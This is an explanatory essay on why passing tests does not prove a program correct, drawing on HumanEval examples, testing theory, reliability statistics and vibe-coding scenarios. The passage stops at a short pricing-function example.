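# Running code and passing tests as incomplete evidence that a program is correct

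## What is a correct program, and what happens when it is tested?

A computer program is a list of instructions that turns an input into an output. For example, a payroll program turns hours and wages into payslips. A program's specification is a statement of what it must do on every input it may receive, which depends on what somebody wanted from it. People sometimes write the specification down at length, but more often much of it stays in the head of whoever asked for the program. A program is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input, so a wrong output on even one permitted input makes it incorrect.

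Most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all, so developers try some. A test is one run of the program on a chosen input, together with a way of deciding whether the result is right, called the oracle. The oracle is often a stored answer worked out beforehand, but it can also be a second, trusted program or a person looking at the screen. The tests that a program must pass make up its test suite. A careful tester includes edge cases, which are unusual but permitted inputs such as an empty list or an employee who started work on 29 February, because programs often fail on them.

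When people say that a program "works", they may mean that it runs, that it passes its tests, or that it is correct. A program runs if it starts, finishes without crashing and produces some output, so a payroll program that pays everybody nothing still runs. It passes its tests if it agrees with the oracle on the inputs tested. To be correct, it must also behave as it should on all the other inputs, about which the test suite contains no direct information.

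Professional programmers have always had to work with incomplete evidence from tests, but they can also check a program by reading its code. AI systems now write programs on request for people who can't read code.

### A wrong program that passed

A small example of this gap comes from HumanEval, a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval with 164 short problems in the programming language Python, all written by hand. Each problem has a description in English, usually with an example or two, a handful of tests, and a reference solution, which is the answer the benchmark's makers accept as right.

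Task 58 calls for a function, a small self-contained piece of a program, that returns the "sorted unique common elements for two lists". Given the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the right answer is [2, 3]. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which re-checked benchmark answers with many more tests, uses ChatGPT's answer to this task as its opening example. ChatGPT's program found the elements the two lists share, removed duplicates and sorted the result, which completed the task. But the last line, `return list(set(common_elems))`, turns the sorted list into a set and then back into a list.

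A Python set contains no duplicates and, according to the documentation of Python's *sets* module, does not record the position of its elements or the order in which they were added. So the program's last line discards the sorted order. The program still passed all four original tests, including the one with [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], for which it correctly returned [2, 3, 4]. But on [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], it returned [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

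The reason is how Python stores a small set. It puts the items in a row of numbered slots. The smallest row has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, according to *setobject.h* in the source code of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. A small positive whole number goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. When the program turns the set back into a list, Python reads the slots from left to right. josh.r (2019) explained to someone on Python's bug tracker who had mistaken the resulting order for a bug that small consecutive numbers will often look sorted for this reason, even though Python hasn't sorted them. The table shows these steps for the four original tests and for the input that exposed the fault.

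| Common elements | Slots | Order read back | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 5, 653 | 1, 5, and a later free slot | 1, 5, 653 | Pass |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Pass |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Pass |
| none | none | empty list | Pass |
| 1, 6, 8 | 1, 6, 0 | 8, 1, 6 | Fail |

Dividing 8 by 8 leaves a remainder of 0, so 8 goes in slot 0 and comes out first. The position of 653 in the top row is also luck. Both 653 and 5 leave a remainder of 5, so Python had to put 653 in another slot, which happened to be further along the row.

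The original tests nearly caught this error. Three of the four have an 8 in the first list, but none has an 8 in the second, so 8 is never among the common elements that reach the faulty line. If the test that used [3, 2] had used [3, 2, 8] instead, the program would have returned [8, 2, 3] and failed. In the benchmark as OpenAI published it, two of the four tests also repeat the worked examples in the task description, which the AI system sees before it answers. Only two tests are new, and one of those uses an empty list, so just one new test has lists with any elements in common.

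As josh.r pointed out about similar cases, another version of Python or another interpreter could easily give a different order, so the same program might have passed on one computer and failed on another. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of how well AI systems understand their own mistakes, includes another wrong answer to task 58. That program returns the shared elements straight from a set without sorting them, and the paper lists it among answers that ignore part of the specification.

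### False passes and false rejections

ChatGPT's program is a false pass, meaning a wrong program that passes its test suite. The opposite error is a false rejection, a correct program that fails. These two errors and the two cases in which the test result is right make up a two-by-two table.

| | Passes the test suite | Fails the test suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct program** | Rightly accepted | False rejection |
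| **Wrong program** | False pass | Rightly rejected |

Someone who watches the tests pass knows that the program belongs in the left-hand column, but can't tell from the tests alone which row it is in.

Papers on AI benchmarks and software testers use opposite terms for a test result that misses a defect. The papers call it a false positive, because they treat "this program is correct" as the positive finding. Testers are looking for defects, so their positive finding is a defect, and the glossary of the testing company imbus therefore calls a result that misses one a false negative. Both usages are reasonable, but the term "false pass" avoids the ambiguity.

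Incorrect programs can easily pass when tests are thin, and in several HumanEval suites the section meant for edge cases tests nothing. Task 64, for example, is to count the vowels in a word. After seven ordinary checks, the edge-case section of its test code contains only `assert True`, which succeeds whatever the program does. Someone left a reminder above the task to "Add more test cases."

False rejections usually happen because the tests conflict with the task description. Task 75 is to decide whether a number is the product of three primes, and the description limits the input to numbers below 100. Six of its ten tests use larger numbers, up to 1,001. A program that handles every number below 100 correctly and rejects anything larger as invalid meets the specification as written but fails the tests. Liu and colleagues write that many task descriptions don't specify which inputs are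 allowed or how to handle invalid ones, so a capable system can fail because it interprets the task differently from whoever wrote the tests.

### How benchmarks grade programs

Tests can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones, but they are still used for grading because the older method, comparing a program's text with that of a reference solution, works badly. Two programs can look entirely different and do the same thing, and a wrong program can differ from the reference solution by one word. Chen and colleagues checked the older method with BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how much wording two texts share, and found that the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. They also argued that human developers already use tests to judge code, since a team will usually accept new code only after it passes them.

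Proof would be the ideal alternative to testing because a proof that a program meets its specification covers all inputs at once. But Liu and colleagues judged in 2023 that a general tool for proving arbitrary benchmark answers correct was out of reach, and benchmark makers kept using tests.

The grader gives the AI system the task description, then runs the code it returns against hidden tests, which the program's author, human or AI, does not see while writing. Otherwise, the program could just contain the expected answers. The tests run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a harmful program can do no damage. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Benchmarks with larger tasks, such as repairing a fault in existing software, use much the same procedure, and their reference solution is often called the gold patch.

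AI systems usually produce their answers with some randomness, so the same request can yield a good program one time and a bad one the next. The standard measure, pass@k, takes this into account. In words, it is the probability that at least one of k answers, drawn independently for the same task, passes all the tests, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, for each task and count how many pass, c. Then

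$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k answers that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking only failures, and one minus the fraction is the chance of picking at least one answer that passed. The symbol in front stands for the average over all problems.

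Suppose a system answers one task ten times and three answers pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, which is the share of answers that passed. For k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, 21 of which contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. For k = 5, it is about 92%. Allowing more attempts can raise the score a great deal. The 2021 model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one answer per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

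The higher figure, pass@k, is the score of the best of k answers when an oracle that already knows the tests picks it. A person with a hundred candidate programs and no tests has no such oracle, so pass@1 better reflects the result they can expect.

The terminology used with this measure blurs the distinction between passing tests and being correct. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it passes a set of unit tests (tests of one small piece of a program), and they define c as the "number of correct samples". By that definition, ChatGPT's answer to task 58 was correct. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) also defines c as the number of correct samples, even though it uses an extended version of HumanEval, with hundreds of extra tests per task, chosen because the original let wrong programs through. *CodeForge-MA* (2026)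 has a section headed "Pass@1 as Unbiased Functional Correctness". "Unbiased" is a statistical term here, meaning that the estimate does not lean high or low because of which answers the system happened to produce. It does not mean that the tests were good, and a false pass is counted in c like any other pass. With 164 tasks and one answer to each, every false pass adds about 0.6 percentage points to the score.

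### Getting software by asking for it

A benchmark at least has a written description, a reference solution and tests prepared in advance. Most people who ask an AI system for a program have none of these.

Suppose a club treasurer who has never programmed wants a list of the members who paid their fees both last year and this year, in order of membership number. (This is task 58 again, with members in place of numbers.) She describes the list to an AI system, receives a program and runs it. If it crashes, she pastes in the error message and asks for a fix. If the list looks odd, she tells the system what is odd about it. She repeats this until nothing seems wrong, then starts using the program.

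Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI system and judging the result mainly by running it. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. In *From Prompting to Verification*, a survey of people who work this way, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) add that vibe coders deal with faults by asking the AI again instead of tracking down the cause. Professionals also vibe code, and they made up a third of the people surveyed. A professional who becomes suspicious can stop and read the code, but non-programmers, people without training or professional experience in programming, can produce the same software without having that option.

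A Python programmer who read the treasurer's program would see a set on the last line and know within seconds, without needing a failing example, that the order is unreliable. The treasurer can judge the program only by its behaviour on the lists she has tried. While the members who paid twice are numbers 2, 3 and 4, the order is correct, but when member 8 renews, the list starts with 8. She may well notice, since she knows what the list should look like, and the AI system will probably fix it when she complains. But if a later step in the program treats the first name on the list as the longest-standing member and prints a certificate, she never sees the list, and she finds out about the error only if she happens to know who joined first.

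She has the specification in her head, chooses the inputs by using the program, and serves as the oracle, though no one has told her about any of these jobs. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, can take over part of this work by writing tests itself and reporting that they all passed. But she cannot read those tests either. She can judge only by whether the program runs and looks right, and Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which users treated that as a stand-in for correctness.

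## What does a finite number of successful runs establish?

Suppose the club treasurer has run her program on twelve different lists, checked each result by hand and found them all correct. She knows that the program is right on those twelve lists, but logically this implies nothing about a thirteenth, because many incorrect programs would have produced the same twelve results. A single wrong result would have proved the program incorrect, assuming she had checked it properly. Passing tests prove a program correct only if they cover every permitted input or come with an argument that covers the rest.

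The best-known statement of the limits of testing is by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". He argued this from the example of a circuit, in a machine at his university, that multiplied two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 million billion. Each took only some tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who looks only at the circuit's inputs and outputs can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the cases, and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

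Dijkstra stated that line as a corollary about black boxes, though people often quote it as if it dismissed testing altogether. His remedy was to study the mechanism's structure. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes how somebody who does so can sometimes conclude that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". The treasurer can't reason this way because she can't read the program.

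### Trying every input

Computers have become much faster since 1970. At a billion tests a second, one machine would get through Dijkstra's multiplications in about seven months. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, so testing all of them at that rate would take a little over four seconds and could show that the function has no bugs.

But each extra bit of input doubles the testing time. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at the same speed. If the treasurer's program receives two lists of five membership numbers, each between 1 and 100, there are 10^20 possible inputs, which would take more than 3,000 years to test, and her specification allows longer lists.

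Narrowing the claim sometimes leaves few enough inputs to test them all. The software writer Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, gives the example of a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today. That range contains only about 7.3 million dates, so a tester can try every one, and no one will need the dates outside it.

Exhaustive testing also needs an oracle for every input. No person can check 4.3 billion answers, so the tester needs a trusted second program or a check that a computer can run, such as squaring a computed square root and comparing the result with the input. The output must also depend only on the listed inputs. If the clock, a stored file or the Python version can change the result, those are inputs too, and there are more cases to test.

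### When a few tests amount to a proof

Five years after Dijkstra's notes, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that suitably chosen tests can demonstrate the absence of errors without covering every possible input. They studied the rules testers use to choose inputs, which they called criteria. For example, "run every line of the program at least once" is a criterion that many different sets of inputs satisfy.

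Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, sets out their definitions in logical notation. A criterion is reliable for a program if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails. A criterion with both properties is ideal, and passing any one of its test sets proves the program correct. If such a set passed although the program was wrong on some input, then by validity another set that satisfies the criterion would fail. By reliability, every set would then fail, including the one that passed, which is a contradiction.

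ChatGPT's faulty answer to task 58, which lost the sorted order, shows that a rule for choosing tests can have one property without the other. "Use any four pairs of lists" is valid for that program but unreliable, because some choices expose the fault and others don't. "Use only pairs with nothing in common" is reliable but not valid, because the right answer is always an empty list and the program always returns one. "Include the pair [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1]" is both reliable and valid, but a tester would have to know about the fault already to see that.

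This turned out to be a general problem. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the field, describes two later results. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements in general. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties. If a criterion isn't valid, none of its test sets ever fails, so they all agree and the criterion is reliable. Whether a criterion has both properties therefore depends on which faults the program contains, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The survey reports that researchers then mostly gave up looking for ideal criteria and turned to practical approximations.

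Running every line is one such approximation, but Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that neither this nor following every path through the program is usually enough. Task 58 is another example, since all four original tests ran the faulty last line and passed.

The theorem is still useful because it shows that the missing certainty has to come from reasoning. Bougé describes testing as a special case of proof, in which someone first shows that the chosen tests suffice and the computer then runs them. That argument usually rests on what Bougé calls a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the inputs fall into groups and that a program that handles one member of a group correctly will do the same for the rest.

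For example, suppose a payroll program should pay one hourly rate for the first 40 hours and a higher rate after that. Somebody reads the code and sees that it multiplies the hours by a fixed number up to 40, then adds a different fixed number for each further hour. For whole hours, two tests are then enough to show that the pay is correct. If the pay is right for 10 hours, the first number is right, and if it is also right for 50 hours, so is the second. Someone who runs the same two tests without reading the code can't rule out a stray line that treats 37 hours differently.

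### Why there is no universal checker

A computer can't do this reasoning in every case, because no checker can take any program and any specification and always decide correctly whether the program meets the specification. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this for specifications of the sets of numbers that programs list, and the same argument applies to what programs do generally. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it behaves that way.

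No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it meets even a specification as simple as "return the square of the number you receive". This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. Suppose a perfect checker for the squaring specification existed. For any program A and input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program meets the specification if A finishes on i, and otherwise it never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any program finishes on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

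Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must handle every possible program. Rice himself noted that special methods will exist for particular functions, and people do write formal proofs that individual programs are correct. The theorem also allows for a checker that may answer "don't know". It rules out an automatic method that can always determine whether a program returned by an AI system is correct, whatever that program is.

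### How likely is a fault to survive the tests?

Dijkstra also noticed that his multiplier would, in its whole working life, perform only a negligible fraction of the multiplications it was capable of. He argued that it still had to be right on all of them, because nobody could know in advance which ones it would perform. The observation also raises the more modest question of how often a program will fail on the inputs it does receive.

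Suppose that a program fails on a share p of the inputs that come up in use, and that each test input is an independent random draw from those same inputs. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the fault survives n tests with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this probability for faults of different sizes. The middle column uses 764 tests because that is the average number per task in Liu and colleagues' extended version of HumanEval.

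| Fault strikes | Survives 10 tests | Survives 764 tests | Survives 30,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 input in 10 | 35% | practically never | practically never |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.05% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 47% | practically never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 93% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 97% |

Ten tests are quite likely to catch a program that is badly wrong but very unlikely to catch a fault that affects one input in 10,000. Even 764 tests would catch that fault only about 7% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires 29,956 tests, the smallest n for which 0.9999^n is at most 0.05.

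Running the formula backwards gives a bound on p. Suppose that n tests have all passed, and ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising, with a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. The treasurer has only twelve results, so she needs the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12). It gives an upper limit of about 22%,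 so her twelve correct lists are compatible with a program that gets one list in five wrong.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article about events that have not yet happened in the data, warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the treasurer's old method gets one list in ten wrong. If she treats 22% as the new program's failure rate, she will keep the old method, although the new program may well be better. The article recommends using everything known about the case, which for a program includes how hard the task was and who or what wrote the code.

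### Tests must resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, state this as a condition for any prediction from test data, and add that it isn't always easy to meet. They also point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system, for instance, can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

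The treasurer's twelve lists all came from a club in which only members 2, 3 and 4 had paid twice, so they are evidence only about lists of that kind. Once member 8 renews, the program starts receiving lists that her tests could not have included, and the 22% bound on its failure rate no longer applies. An attacker who chooses the input also breaks the assumption that inputs arise the same way the test lists did, and even a failure rate of one in a billion gives no protection against someone who knows which input fails.

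Most professional testers choose inputs they suspect will fail rather than drawing them at random, and this is often a far more efficient way to find faults. If a program mishandles employees who started on 29 February, and start dates are spread evenly over the calendar, a random date exposes the fault about once in 1,461 tries. A tester would need about 4,400 random dates for a 95% chance of finding it, but only one test if they thought of leap years. The drawback is that hand-picked tests don't give a failure rate. If 50 of them pass, 3/50 is not an upper bound on that rate, and how much evidence the passes provide depends on how well the tester guessed where the faults might be.

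### Very high reliability

For systems whose failure could kill people, even ideal random testing is not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing would take for a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure is still 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

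The requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a similar one for airliners, one failure per billion hours, and note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from a program's improvement as developers fix its faults. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

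Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Multiplying the individual failure rates can therefore underestimate how often versions fail together, and measuring that rate directly to the required level takes as much testing as it would for a single program.

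They found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a day and a tester can run each test in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Most systems that control machinery in real time don't work this way. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems*, likewise accepts that testing can establish an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, but not one low enough for aircraft electronics.

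### What a pass should do to belief

The bounds so far concern how often a program fails. The treasurer may also want to know how probable it is that her program is simply correct, and for that she needs some idea of how probable it was before the tests. Call this the prior. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine the two:

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ runs}) = P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong})\,(1-p)^n$$

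A correct program always passes all n runs. A wrong one does so with the probability in the table above, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the more successful runs there are, the more strongly they favour the view that the program is correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into an answer. If a test suite accepts every correct program and a share f of wrong ones, then

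$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + f \times P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 20% of wrong programs pass a test suite, a figure chosen only for illustration. (Researchers estimate real rates by running more tests on programs that have already passed.) On an easy kind of task, an AI system writes a correct program 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct and pass, and 80 of the 400 wrong ones also pass. So 600 of the 680 passing programs, or about 88%, are correct.

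Suppose the same suite is used on a harder kind of task, where the system succeeds only 5% of the time. Of 1,000 programs, 50 are correct and pass, while 950 are wrong, and 190 of those also pass. Only 50 of the 240 passing programs are correct, or about 21%. The tests are as good as before, since a pass still multiplies the odds that a program is correct by five. But on the hard task those odds start at 1 to 19, so a pass raises them only to 5 to 19. For a passing program to have a 95% chance of being correct on this task, the suite could pass no more than about one in 360 wrong programs.

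If the AI system keeps trying until a program passes, and each attempt is independent and equally likely to be right, the first program to pass on the hard task still has only a 21% chance of being correct. More attempts only make it more likely that the user gets a program that passes. Running the same tests again doesn't raise the chance that the program is correct either, and a second suite multiplies the odds of correctness by five again only if it catches 80% of the wrong programs that the first one missed.

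The treasurer doesn't know either number. She has no record of how often the system gets tasks like hers right, and she doesn't know what share of wrong programs her twelve lists would have caught.

### Testing as evidence in ordinary use

Even with these limits, testing provides useful evidence for everyday purposes. Zhu and colleagues open their survey with Dijkstra's line and reply that testing has since become indispensable to software engineering. Littlewood and Strigini are pessimistic about the most critical systems, but they write that accurate predictions of reliability are now possible in many cases where the goal is modest. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

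Many everyday programs need only modest reliability, which testing can establish. If 3,000 representative tests have all passed, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A program with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, used once a week, would fail about once in 19 years. Many people would accept that for a program that keeps a list of club members.

Testing also tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so further testing improves reliability more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The remaining faults can cause failures very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once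 in 5,000 years of running.

Wayne defends testing on more practical grounds. A failed test reveals a real bug, and even a little testing may find one. A tool that tries to prove a program correct takes far more effort and can report problems that don't exist. It also proves only that the program meets its written specification, which may be wrong. Wayne agrees with Dijkstra that a passing test suite can't verify that a bug is absent, but thinks it unreasonable to conclude that testing is an inferior method.

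This seems right for a professional with an automatic oracle, who can run 3,000 tests over lunch. If the treasurer spends a minute checking each list by eye, the same tests will take her 50 hours. She can build up the number more slowly by using the program, and aviation does something similar. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers approve a new aircraft based on prior confidence in its software and perhaps a thousand test flights. That is enough for the first six months with a small fleet, and six months without failures justify the next six with a larger one. But someone is likely to notice a software failure on an aircraft. The treasurer's weekly runs count as tests only when she looks at the list and would notice an error, so certificates printed from a list she never sees add nothing to her twelve.

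## Which kinds of fault does a passing run leave hidden?

Rare inputs are only one reason a wrong program can keep passing. Suppose the owner of a bicycle hire shop that charges £10 an hour asks an AI system for a tool that takes bookings and works out bills. She uses it for a week, it never crashes, and every bill she checks is right. The tool still has several faults, which she missed for different reasons, and another similar week would help her find only some of them.

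### Inputs nobody tried

The owner wants the tool to bill whole hours, rounding to the nearest hour and rounding half-hours up. The AI system used Python's built-in `round` function, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number. Hires of 1.5 and 3.5 hours correctly become 2 and 4, but 2.5 hours also becomes 2 instead of 3. She happened to check a 1.5-hour hire and a 3.5-hour hire, saw both round up and was satisfied, so the tool now undercharges by £10 for every 2.5-hour hire.

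Odd times and formats cause similar trouble. A hire that runs past midnight can come out as negative hours if the tool subtracts one clock time from another, and a form that expects "7.50" may misread "7,50". These faults are in principle the easiest to find, because one run on the right input exposes them to anybody who knows what the answer should be, but somebody has to think of that input or stumble on it.

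### Answers nobody knows

At the end of July the tool reports takings of £6,440, but £1,200 of this is deposits that the owner will have to give back when twelve bicycles are returned. Her bank statement doesn't reveal the error, because the deposits are in her account too. The input is ordinary and the wrong answer is on the screen, but she has no correct figure to compare it with, since she was relying on the tool to provide one.

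Testers call the difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is correct the oracle problem. Weyuker (1982) wrote about programs that nobody can practically test in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. The standard survey of the problem is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015). A specification precise enough for a computer to check can serve as the oracle. Without one, testers may be able to derive an oracle from an older version of the program, its documentation, or known relationships between its outputs.

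Some failures can be recognized without such a source, because a crash is almost always a fault whatever the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this general knowledge an implicit oracle. It is the only automatic oracle the shop owner has, and it catches a good deal. In one study they cite, 60% of the web applications examined showed anomalies and execution failures. But it misses an error such as counting deposits as income, because that doesn't make the tool crash.

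When nothing else can show whether a program's output is correct, a person has to judge it. The survey counted 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012, and only 56 were about coping without an automatic oracle. Some of those describe ways to make judging easier. In one set of case studies, people judged tests faster and more accurately when the made-up text in them looked like real language.

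An oracle can itself be wrong, either by accepting an incorrect result (a false pass) or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). The survey calls an oracle sound if it allows no false passes, and complete if it causes no false rejections. An owner who accepts any plausible total is nearly complete, because she will seldom reject a correct one, but far from sound, because she will also accept plausible totals that are wrong.

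### Time, load, stored data and other users

On a busy Saturday, Anna and Ben both try to book the last free bicycle at almost the same moment.

| Step | Anna's request | Ben's request | Free bicycles on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads that 1 is free | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads that 1 is free | 1 |
| 3 | Confirms, records 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Confirms, records 0 | 0 |

Both customers receive a confirmation. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which request reaches each step first. The owner tested only by herself on one computer, so steps 1 and 2 never happened so close together.

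Other faults appear only on certain dates, with more data or on a new machine. On the night the clocks go back, a hire from six in the evening to nine in the morning lasts 16 hours, but the tool bills 15. After two years, the tool has to search 20,000 stored bookings whenever somebody opens the calendar, and the page takes half a minute to load. If the owner moves the tool to a rented server that uses American dates, a booking for 3/4 may change from 3 April to 4 March.

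Dates, stored data and server settings are inputs too, but the owner doesn't see them on the booking form, so she may not think of testing them. She can repeat the same booking fifty times and get the right result every time, because the input that would expose the fault hasn't changed.

### Requirements missing from both the code and the tests

The owner assumes that customers pay for the extra time when they return a bicycle late, so she never mentions it. The tool bills only for the hours booked, so a bicycle booked for two hours and returned after five earns her £20 instead of £50.

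She then asks the AI system to test the tool. It writes twenty tests, one of which books two hours and expects a bill of £20, and all of them pass. None involves a late return, because the system worked from the same description and the same code. Another twenty tests written the same way would probably miss late returns too.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case, from a benchmark made from repairs to existing software, in which the test never tried the kind of input that would expose the fault. The task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, starts a database program and gives it the password. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text in case it is, for example, a number. Twenty-five wrong patches (proposed code changes) left out the conversion but passed, because the original test tried only the password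 "secret", which is already text.

Tests derived from the code itself are especially likely to miss its faults, because those faults can end up in the expected answers. AI systems can sometimes work out what the code was meant to do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) cites earlier research which found that language models write tests that expose faults in the code they were given, but less often than when they start from a correct version. Documentation also helps them infer the intended behaviour, but the shop owner has none, and only she knows the rule about late returns.

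### Properties that no single run can show

Some run would expose each fault so far to a person who knew what to look for, but no run would expose the next one. Customers can sign in to the tool with an email address and a password. The tool replies "No such customer" if the address isn't on file, and "Wrong password" if it is but the password is wrong. Both replies are accurate and helpful, but a stranger can use them to find out who the shop's customers are, which the owner has promised to keep private.

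Suppose the stranger enters Anna's address with a guessed password, and the tool replies "Wrong password". A safe tool that gave this reply to every failed attempt would have produced the same run. The two tools differ only in how they would have replied if Anna had not been a customer, which this run does not test.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general account of such cases. They call the record of one run a trace. A trace property is a rule that applies to each trace separately, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". A single run that breaks this rule shows that the program is at fault. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of runs a program can produce, so judging it may require comparing runs. One of their examples is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect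 on what users without that access observe.

They illustrate the difference with a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing between them. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. A second program always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so someone who inspected the runs one at a time would have no grounds for objecting to any of them, even though the second program reveals the secret every time.

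A single run also can't show whether a program meets a requirement about an average. If the owner's web host promises a mean response time below one second over all runs, one booking, whether fast or slow, doesn't show whether the host is keeping that promise.

The owner could find the leak in her sign-in page by entering one address that is on file and one that isn't, with the same wrong password, and comparing the replies. Even if the replies matched, the page could still leak which addresses are on file in some other way, for example by taking longer to respond to them. Clarkson and Schneider describe a method of proof for one class of hyperproperties but say that they have no complete method for all of them. Ordinary functional tests reveal little about whether AI-written code is secure in practice.

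A finite test also can't detect violations of some trace properties. Guaranteed service, for example, requires a system to eventually answer every request. If a customer's receipt hasn't arrived after an hour, it might still arrive later, so no finite run can prove that it never will.

### Running a line is not checking it

Developers often describe how thorough a test suite is by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. (A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision, such as whether the customer is a member.) Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is right, as the tool's pricing function shows:

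```python
def hire_price(hours, member):
    price = 10 * hours
    if member:
        price = price - 10
    return price
```

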